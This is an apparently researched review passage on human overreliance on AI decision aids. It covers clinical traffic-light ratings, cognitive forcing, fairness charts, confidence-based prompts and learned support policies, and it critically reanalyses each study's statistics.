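Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets was 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% would produce a red light, because their average of about 82% is below that accuracy. Ratings of 99%, 98% and 97% would produce orange, because green requires all three models to give a rating of 100%. A physician would therefore see orange whether the average rating was just above 90% or close to 100%.

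Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The difference is statistically significant, but the true benefit could be anywhere from barely noticeable to very large.

That score combines the cases with flawed advice and the cases with correct advice. An average gain of about 7.5 points could mean a gain of 15 points on the flawed cases and no change on the others. It could also mean a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the others, which would leave most hospitals worse off. If only 5% of recommendations were flawed, this second pattern would lower the average score by almost 4 points. A hospital should ask for the two scores separately before adopting the light.

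Everyone in the treatment group received both the accuracy figure and the light, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The light seems more likely to have helped. The accuracy figure described ChatGPT's performance on standard datasets, which was presumably far better than its performance in the trial, where half of the recommendations contained planted errors. A physician who assumed the figure applied to the trial would have trusted the recommendations too much. But the figure may have worked as the researchers intended, by reminding physicians that the model is fallible. A trial with four groups (neither part, the figure alone, the light alone, and both) could separate the effects.

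The higher scores also don't show that the physicians' thinking became less biased, because the light gave them new information about each case, in effect a second opinion from three models. Even a physician with no automation bias would do better with it. To measure how much of the benefit comes from thinking harder, an evaluator could show another group the same colours in random order. Random colours carry no information, so any improvement in that group would have to come from the extra attention.

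Planted errors may also be easier for the light to detect than real ones. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models that rated ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. It might well reject an error that a researcher had inserted but accept one it had made itself, and the other two models may make some of the same mistakes. The light should therefore also be tested on the model's own errors.

### Telling people what errors to expect

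If the aid often mistakes old scars for pneumonia, the doctor can check the patients who have scars. Suppose 15 of her 100 patients do, and the aid is wrong about 9 of them. Checking those 15 takes 45 minutes and exposes four or five errors. This is about as efficient as following the red light, and it needs no confidence figures. But the aid is also wrong about 11 of the other 85 patients, and she may trust it too much on those because she thinks she knows where it goes wrong.

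It may matter when people receive information about an AI system. In a 2023 experiment, Ha and Kim tested four debiasing strategies with each of three types of explanation, using 12 groups. The strategies either gave people additional information or changed how the information reached them. Providing information in advance reduced confirmation bias. One plausible reason is that people who have not yet formed an opinion have nothing to defend. A doctor who learns about a weakness in the system before opening a patient's file can apply that knowledge evenly. If she learns about it after settling on heart failure, she may remember it only when she wants to dismiss a recommendation of pneumonia.

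Ha and Kim also found that people trusted the AI more with text explanations than with visual ones, and that text particularly helped people who decided quickly. But more trust is an improvement only if people trust the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations led people without AI experience to switch to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. Ha and Kim's result is therefore a reason to test text explanations carefully, especially with people who decide quickly.

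### Showing people that an AI is biased

Some errors mainly affect one group of people, and users rarely notice this by themselves, as the hiring experiment by Kuhl and Bush showed. A designer could warn users about the bias, but a written warning competes for attention with everything else on the screen. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023) cites research in which slanted titles changed how people remembered a chart. In another study it cites, people read a caption about an inconspicuous feature of a line chart but still took away the more conspicuous one. Users might likewise overlook a line of text under a vivid heat map.

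The design of a chart can also hide a bias without misstating any figures. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared two displays of the same model's behaviour, one of which used design features associated with lower perceived bias in earlier experiments. People who saw that version thought the model less biased, by 0.27 standard deviations, and trusted it more, by 0.20. Their comprehension hardly changed (0.07). These effects are small, but they came from presentation alone, so a hospital should be wary of judging a vendor's fairness display by how much it reassures people.

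*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chart of an AI's ethnic bias makes people's own decisions fairer. The 48 online participants in the United States, half African-American and half white, decided whether to grant parole to people described in short profiles. The researchers based the profiles on real criminal records, which they altered so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history or reoffending.

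Each participant made decisions under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with the recommendations plus the chart. The chart showed how large the AI's bias was, which group it disadvantaged and how much each feature contributed. The recommendations were designed to be right exactly half the time, and the figures in the chart were randomly generated.

| Result | No AI | Recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
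|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Accuracy gap between races (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap between sexes (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance without any bias (calculated) | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 59% | 57% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 76 | 73 | 65 |

Daish and colleagues measured the difference between each participant's accuracy for the two racial groups, ignoring its direction. These gaps shrank, and they conclude that the chart made decisions fairer. But the gaps that chance alone would produce also shrank. When a participant makes eight decisions, four for each race, one extra mistake changes the gap by 25 points, compared with about 6 points for 32 decisions.

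The chance figures in the table assume a participant with no bias who is right 60% of the time for everyone. The observed gaps are about the same size or smaller. They can be smaller because some profiles are easier than others, which reduces the role of chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and judged the extra variability from the unequal numbers of decisions to be non-significant, but the calculation above suggests that this variability could explain the whole result. Giving every participant the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether it does.

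The study also reports that participants' average share of correct parole denials rose from 45% without AI to 53% with recommendations and 63% with the chart. The 45% is hard to reconcile with an overall accuracy of 60%. Half of the candidates reoffended, so a participant who is right about 60% of candidates must be right in at least 56% of the denials they make. The average may have counted participants who denied nobody parole as 0% correct. If so, the average would rise with the number of decisions, because participants would be most likely to deny nobody when they made only eight.

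If the gaps between groups really did narrow, the recommendations may have contributed more than the chart. The gap between races fell by about 10 points when people received recommendations and by another 6 with the chart. *Beyond Isolation* (2025) describes research suggesting that accurate, unbiased recommendations can reduce people's biases. The parole recommendations treated all groups alike but were no more accurate than a coin toss.

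The chart did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and it made the system harder to use. Participants identified the amount of bias correctly in 65% of their answers and its direction in 60%, even though they had watched a video explaining the chart. A simpler statement, such as "This AI wrongly recommends denying parole to more Black candidates than white ones", might be easier to understand and would be worth comparing with the chart.

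### First impressions

People also judge an aid by how it performs in their first few cases. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, participants who saw the system's strengths first made more errors. In two studies that Wang and Baiocchi cite, early mistakes by the system led people to rely on it too little.

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Under the rule used earlier to estimate accuracy from small samples, ten correct answers out of ten suggest an accuracy of 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. The true figure for the remaining mammograms was 70%. A radiologist could therefore have reasoned sensibly from those ten suggestions and still trusted the system far too much. No participant saw the errors first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order mattered.

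A hospital doctor's first impression of an AI aid depends largely on luck. If the aid is right for 95% of patients, about 60% of doctors will see no errors among their first ten patients, and about 9% will see two or more. The first group may conclude that the aid is never wrong, while the second may conclude that it fails for at least one patient in five.

The hospital could run a practice session on films whose diagnosis is known, instead of relying on luck. Twenty films with one error would match an aid that is right for 95% of patients, but one error would teach doctors little about how the aid fails. It might be better to include several errors of different kinds and tell doctors clearly that errors are more common in the session than on the ward. The hospital should vary where the errors appear, since a session that opened with three of them might make doctors suspicious of the aid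 for weeks.

### Training and self-assessment

A doctor can know how accurate the aid is and still misuse it if she misjudges her own accuracy. The overconfident junior doctor is right in 65% of cases but believes she is right in 85%. If she learns that the aid is right in 80%, she will feel justified in overruling it, so she also needs to know how often she is right herself.

A short quiz won't measure her accuracy well. If she gets 13 of 20 test films right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the hospital can't tell whether she is better or worse than the aid. With 65 right out of 100, the range narrows to about 55% to 74%, enough to show that the aid is better overall. Separate scores for different kinds of film would be more useful still, because she might be better than the aid at recognising scars and worse at spotting faint pneumonias, but they would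 need more films.

A lesson in how machine learning works might also help, because a doctor who understands that a model learns from past examples has reason to be careful with patients who differ from those examples, such as children if the model learned mostly from adults. A lesson that taught only that AI makes mistakes would have the same drawbacks as a general warning.

People with AI experience seem less willing to follow AI suggestions, whether right or wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, wrong suggestions misled participants with AI experience 32% of the time and those without it 40% of the time. But with text explanations, experienced participants switched to correct suggestions 51% of the time, compared with 77% for the others. This comparison was descriptive, and people who already use AI differ from those who don't in many ways, so it can't show what training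 would do.

Physicians in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of instruction, so training doesn't fully protect them from it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in that trial consulted the chatbot, so the errors may have worsened the performance of those who read them by more than the average across all participants.

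Neither of the group's trials can show whether training helps, because everyone in both was trained, for at least 10 hours in the second. The benefit of the traffic light was in addition to any effect of the training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. It notes that evaluation of automation bias at this stage of training remains limited. A medical school could measure the effect of such a course by teaching it to half of a class before a test that includes both correct and flawed advice, and to the other half after the test.

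### Incentives and feedback

Accuracy figures and lessons are designed for people who want to find the AI's errors and only need to know how. According to the cost-benefit account, people may also need a reason to try. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested incentives together with feedback. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

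Some participants could consult an AI chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. These participants consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

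Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. If people reacted the same way whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy, access to it would improve their results as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (0.375 × 25 = 0.625 × 15), so the figures don't show that consulting it was a mistake. The increase in confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer is unlikely to recheck it.

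In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they had been right. They expected this to make people deliberate more and override the chatbot's errors. The payments and feedback did improve performance, and Shaw and Nave think they may partly reduce surrender, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. This is compatible with the maze result, since a bonus can reduce overreliance without removing it. Because the same participants received both payments and feedback, the experiment can't show what either would do alone.

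A hospital would struggle to provide feedback like this. Participants learned the right answer within seconds, but a doctor may wait days for a confirmed diagnosis or never get one. If she accepts the aid's wrong diagnosis of pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics, the patient may recover from a viral infection anyway, and both she and the aid will appear to have been right. She is more likely to hear about a missed pneumonia, because that patient may come back.

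The hospital could instead send her a monthly list of patients whose correct diagnosis is now known from later tests. If the aid is right for 95% of patients, a random list of 20 would contain only one of its errors on average, so the list should include extra cases where she and the aid disagreed. It should also include some where they agreed, so that she also learns of errors they both made.

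## Choosing which people and which cases get the intervention

A hospital that adds a prompt to its AI aid will probably show it for every patient, although most of the aid's recommendations are correct. Suppose the aid gives low-confidence recommendations for 30 of a doctor's 100 patients, of which 18 are correct, and high-confidence recommendations for the other 70, of which 62 are correct. The prompt raises her accuracy by 20 percentage points where the aid is wrong and lowers it by 5 where the aid is right.

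| Patients who get the prompt | Errors prevented | Errors caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| The 70 the aid is sure about | 1.6 | 3.1 | −1.5 |
| The 30 the aid is unsure about | 2.4 | 0.9 | +1.5 |

The prompt takes up her time and achieves nothing when it is used on everyone. If it is used only on the 30 doubtful cases, it prevents more errors than it causes and takes less than a third of the time.

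The break-even rule also works for a single case. With a gain *g* and a loss *l*, a remedy is worth using if the chance that the AI is right is below *g*/(*g* + *l*), which is 80% here. To apply this rule, a system has to estimate how likely the AI is to be wrong and how likely the person is to be right without the AI, because a doctor who can't read the film herself has no better answer to use instead. It also has to estimate whether this person responds to the remedy, since *g* and *l* are averages over people who may react very differently.

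After their 2021 meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues proposed using cognitive forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. They hoped people would then tolerate designs they dislike.

### Biases as distorted weights

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, built a selection rule on a mathematical model of bias. They start from Bayes' theorem, which describes how a rational person combines what she believed beforehand with new evidence, and add an exponent to each part:

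P(Ỹ | D, f(M)) ∝ P(D | Ỹ)^α × P(f(M) | Ỹ)^β × P_pr(Ỹ)^γ

Ỹ is the person's decision, D is the information about the case, f(M) is the AI's output, and P_pr is the prior, her belief before seeing either. ∝ means "is proportional to". If all three exponents are 1, she is rational. If β is above 1, she gives the AI's output too much weight, which is anchoring on the AI. If γ is above 1, she gives her prior belief too much weight, which is confirmation bias. If β is below −1, she shows the "weak evidence effect", in which weak evidence for an answer pushes people towards the opposite one.

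Suppose a cough makes the doctor think pneumonia is twice as likely as not. Together, the X-ray and blood test findings are 12 times as common in patients without pneumonia as in patients with it. The aid recommends "pneumonia", which it does four times as often for patients who have it as for patients who don't. Multiplying the three ratios gives the odds of pneumonia.

| | Findings | Aid | Prior | Odds | Probability of pneumonia |
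|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1/12 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 40% |
| Anchoring (β = 2) | 1/12 | 4² = 16 | 2 | 8/3 | 73% |
| Confirmation bias (γ = 2) | 1/12 | 4 | 2² = 4 | 4/3 | 57% |

Without bias, she would overrule the aid. Either bias makes her accept its recommendation.

As with the weight of evidence, this calculation is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If the doctor and the aid have both read the same film, the evidence probably isn't independent, and the rational β might be below 1.

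### More time for doubtful cases

Rastogi and colleagues focus on anchoring. On one account, people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but adjusting takes effort, so they stop at the first answer that seems plausible. If so, more time should help them adjust further, even if they see the recommendation from the start.

In their first experiment, 47 online participants predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. Each participant had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine students, and couldn't move on early. Eight of the AI's 36 predictions were "probes", correct predictions that the researchers had reversed.

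Participants disagreed with 48% of the probes when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. A line fitted to all four time limits gives an increase of 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 27.

Extra time seems to have helped participants much less in catching the AI's own mistakes. The AI was right on 21 of the 36 students, so it must have made seven errors on the 28 predictions that the researchers left alone. However long they had, participants disagreed with only about 10% of those 28 predictions, so they caught at most about three of the seven errors. People may find it easier to spot an error that a researcher has planted in a case the AI could solve than one the AI made itself.

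Agreement is also an imperfect measure of anchoring here, because the stated accuracy of 85% gave participants good reason to agree often.

The second experiment tested a rule that gives people more time when the AI's confidence is lower. Rastogi and colleagues show that the best rule gives low-confidence cases the maximum time and high-confidence cases the minimum, provided that extra time never lowers accuracy on the former and never raises it on the latter. They allowed 25 seconds for cases below 75% confidence and 10 seconds for cases above it. They also withheld three of the facts about each student from the AI, so that the 479 participants had information it lacked.

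| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Same time for all | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time set by confidence | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time set by confidence, with the reason | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The last group also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high". Only this group did clearly better on students for whom the AI was unsure and wrong, and it still did far worse on them than people without AI. Extra time without the label made almost no difference. The label may explain most of the improvement, but no group saw it with equal time for every student, so the experiment can't separate the label's effect from that of the extra time.

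Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with AI. Rastogi and colleagues think the rule may have backfired on the confident predictions. People who weren't told why the time limits changed agreed with 84% of the confident predictions, compared with 88% in the groups with equal or random time. The long waits always came with the AI's least confident predictions, which may have made the AI look worse than it was. A doctor could get the same impression from an aid that drew her attention only to its least confident predictions.

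### Comparing the person with the AI

Low confidence is a reason to doubt an AI only if the person is likely to do better. If the AI's confidence in its reading of an X-ray is 60%, and the doctor is right on only half of such X-rays, making her think for herself will probably add errors.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, developed a way to estimate how likely a person is to be right about a particular case. Their participants judged from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The method has four steps:

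1. The person judges 20 cases alone.
2. Software infers rules from her answers, such as "a manager over 40 earns more than $50,000".
3. She corrects any rules that don't match how she decides.
4. For a new case, the software finds the ten most similar cases with known answers. It uses her rules to predict what she would have said about each one, and counts how often she would have been right.

Less similar cases get less weight, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If all ten cases have a weight of 0.5 and she would have been right on eight of them, her estimated chance of being right is (8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 10 = 65%, not 80%.

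In a test with 30 people, this method correctly chose whether to rely on the person or the AI in 76% of the cases where only one of them was right. Using the AI's confidence alone gave the correct choice in 67%. Ma and colleagues found no relation between participants' confidence and their accuracy in a small study, so simply asking people how sure they are may not work as an alternative.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants and an AI that was right on 14 of 20 cases. Three designs used the estimates for the person and the AI.

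| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Recommendation with the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Recommendation with both estimates on screen | 75.8% |
| Person answers first when she is likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| Recommendation hidden when she is likelier to be right | 75.4% |

All three designs did better than showing the AI's confidence, but the difference was statistically significant at the usual level only for the design that changed the order (p = 0.027, compared with 0.078 for the other two). That design also doesn't make everyone answer first, which would be wasteful where the AI is much better than they are.

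The last design hides doubtful recommendations, although participants could still see an explanation of them. People using it followed the AI's wrong recommendations significantly less often than people who saw the AI's confidence. But when the AI was right and the software expected the person to do better, they did significantly worse than people using either of the other two designs, because they never saw the correct recommendation. When the AI was unsure but right, they also did worse than people who saw its confidence. Ma and colleagues suspect that participants got used to working alone and began to ignore good advice.

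A hospital could reduce that loss by hiding the recommendation only until the doctor has answered. It would also have to collect enough of her unaided diagnoses to model her, and an X-ray is much harder to turn into rules than five facts about a stranger's job and family.

Displaying the estimates has drawbacks. About a quarter of the participants who saw them doubted that software could judge their ability, and a similar share ignored the estimates. A few lost confidence when their own figure was low. Losing confidence is useful if the figure is right, but it could do harm if the software has underestimated a good doctor.

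### Does forcing help only keen thinkers?

Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, is a popular criterion for deciding who should get a remedy. Researchers often cite the meal experiment as evidence that cognitive forcing helps only people who score high on this trait. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the median. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

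| Result when the AI was wrong | High: ordinary explanations | High: forcing | Low: ordinary explanations | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Ingredient and replacement both right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient to remove | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

Forcing improved the first choice in both groups, by 21 and 17 points, and both gains were statistically significant. On the full answer, only the high group's gain was significant, but that doesn't show that the groups differ, and Buçinca and colleagues did not report a test of the difference. Judging from the published standard errors, the 4-point gap between the two groups' gains on the first choice has a standard error of about 8 points, and the 6-point gap on the full answer has one of about 4, so either gap could be due to chance.

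The claim that forcing helps only keen thinkers is therefore too strong. A more cautious reading is that forcing helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, and that the high group may have been better at finding the best replacement afterwards. When the AI overlooked the rice, it suggested replacements for the carrots, so participants had to find a substitute for rice themselves. That required knowing which foods taste similar, which a pause doesn't teach.

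The high group also followed the AI's wrong choices more often than the low group, so people who enjoy thinking hard are not necessarily less prone to overreliance. The low group made more mistakes of its own, so a smaller share of its wrong decisions came from following the AI.

People with a high need for cognition also trusted and liked forcing less than ordinary explanations, while the ratings of those with a low need for cognition hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest trying stricter forcing on the low group, who might benefit more and still accept it, but they didn't test this.

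Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, found no sign that need for cognition matters. They had 288 online participants accept or reject loan applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. People with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than the others and found the task no easier. The estimate for accuracy was precise enough to make a large difference unlikely. When asked what had mattered to their decisions, both groups ranked the explanation above the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano had expected people with a low need for cognition to do the opposite.

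The loan study doesn't contradict the meal experiment on forcing, because everyone with an AI saw its advice immediately. An earlier study by the same researchers comes closer to testing forcing. Participants judging job applications could open explanations on demand, a mild form of forcing, and need for cognition made no difference to their accuracy or overreliance. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less as tasks get harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found no evidence that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on overreliance in hard mazes.

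A hospital would therefore learn little from giving its doctors a personality questionnaire. A more direct measure is how often each doctor accepts wrong recommendations on films with a known diagnosis. Repeating the test with the prompt would show who responds to it.

### Systems that learn which support to give

Designers can also use software that learns from data which support suits each person and case. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did this for decisions about prescribing exercise in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions lead to the most reward. "Offline" means that it learns from existing records, so it doesn't experiment on people while they rely on it.

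For the doctor's aid, the software would need a description of the situation, such as the aid's confidence and the doctor's need for cognition. The actions would be the kinds of support it can offer, such as an explanation without a recommendation, or advice on demand. The reward could be 1 for each correct diagnosis, or her score on a later test without the aid. In each situation, the software estimates how much total reward each kind of support will eventually bring and picks the kind with the highest estimate. It counts later rewards because hiding an answer may make her less accurate today but teach her something she can use next week.

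The researchers collected records from 142 people who received four kinds of support at random. They then trained one policy to maximise accuracy, another to maximise learning and others to balance the two. They tested policies in experiments with 316 and 964 participants.

The policy trained for accuracy led to significantly more accurate decisions than the alternatives, both for people with a high need for cognition and for those with a low one, and the person and AI together outperformed either alone. This is a better result than most fixed designs have achieved, and the larger of the two experiments replicated it.

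Learning was harder to improve. The policy trained to improve it produced significantly more learning than the accuracy policy only in the smaller experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. The larger experiment didn't confirm this, so it may have been a chance result. Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a weak signal in the data and the lack of any type of support that reliably helps people learn. A hospital can't yet count on one policy to deliver both accurate diagnoses now and skilled doctors later.

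The data also showed that people with a low need for cognition rarely asked for advice when it was available on demand, so giving them this option is close to giving them no AI.

A hospital would need its own records, because a policy learned from exercise prescriptions may not work for X-rays. To collect them, it would have to vary the support at random for a while, preferably on X-rays with a known diagnosis. It would also have to update the policy to account for the changes with repeated use that Wang and Baiocchi describe. A policy based on a doctor's cautious first week could be wrong for her by the third month.

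### When the AI is confidently wrong

Any system that prompts users only when the AI's confidence is low will miss the AI's high-confidence errors. In the example at the start, the AI is wrong for 20 patients. Eight of them are among the 70 patients for whom its confidence is high, so those eight cases would not trigger the prompt.

In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, the AI was right on only 70% of the predictions it was confident about, so a similar share of its errors, 6 of 16, fell among the students for whom people had just 10 seconds. People might not have corrected many of these errors with more time, since people without AI got only 30% of those students right even with 25 seconds. The rule would do more harm to the decisions of a specialist who knows more than the AI about such cases.

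In the loan study, a more extreme example, Cau and Spano chose the applications so that the AI was right on two of the four confident predictions and three of the four unsure ones. The odds that participants followed a prediction were still more than three times as high when the AI was confident. Intervening only on the unsure predictions would have left people without help on the confident ones, where the AI was wrong more often.

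Estimating the person's likelihood of being right, as well as the AI's, may help. When the AI was confident but wrong, participants in Ma's experiment did better if the system took account of both. But the AI made only two such errors in the 20 cases, so this result depends on two census profiles. The system must also correctly estimate that the person is more likely to be right than the AI. When it wrongly favoured the AI, accuracy was much lower with all three designs.

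A safer system would use at least one signal that doesn't come from the AI, and the obvious choice is the doctor's own first answer. In the worked example of the hospital's remedy, she disagreed with the aid about 42 patients, including 12 of the 20 for whom it was wrong, and these disagreements didn't depend on the aid's confidence. However, she must record a diagnosis for every patient, and this method misses the other eight errors because she makes them too.

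The hospital could also use the prompt for a random one in ten of the patients for whom the aid's confidence is above the threshold, and compare the aid's answers with those patients' later diagnoses. In the example, that adds 7 prompts per 100 patients. After 1,000 patients, the hospital would have checked 70 confident recommendations and could expect about eight errors. If it found 20, it would know the threshold was too low.
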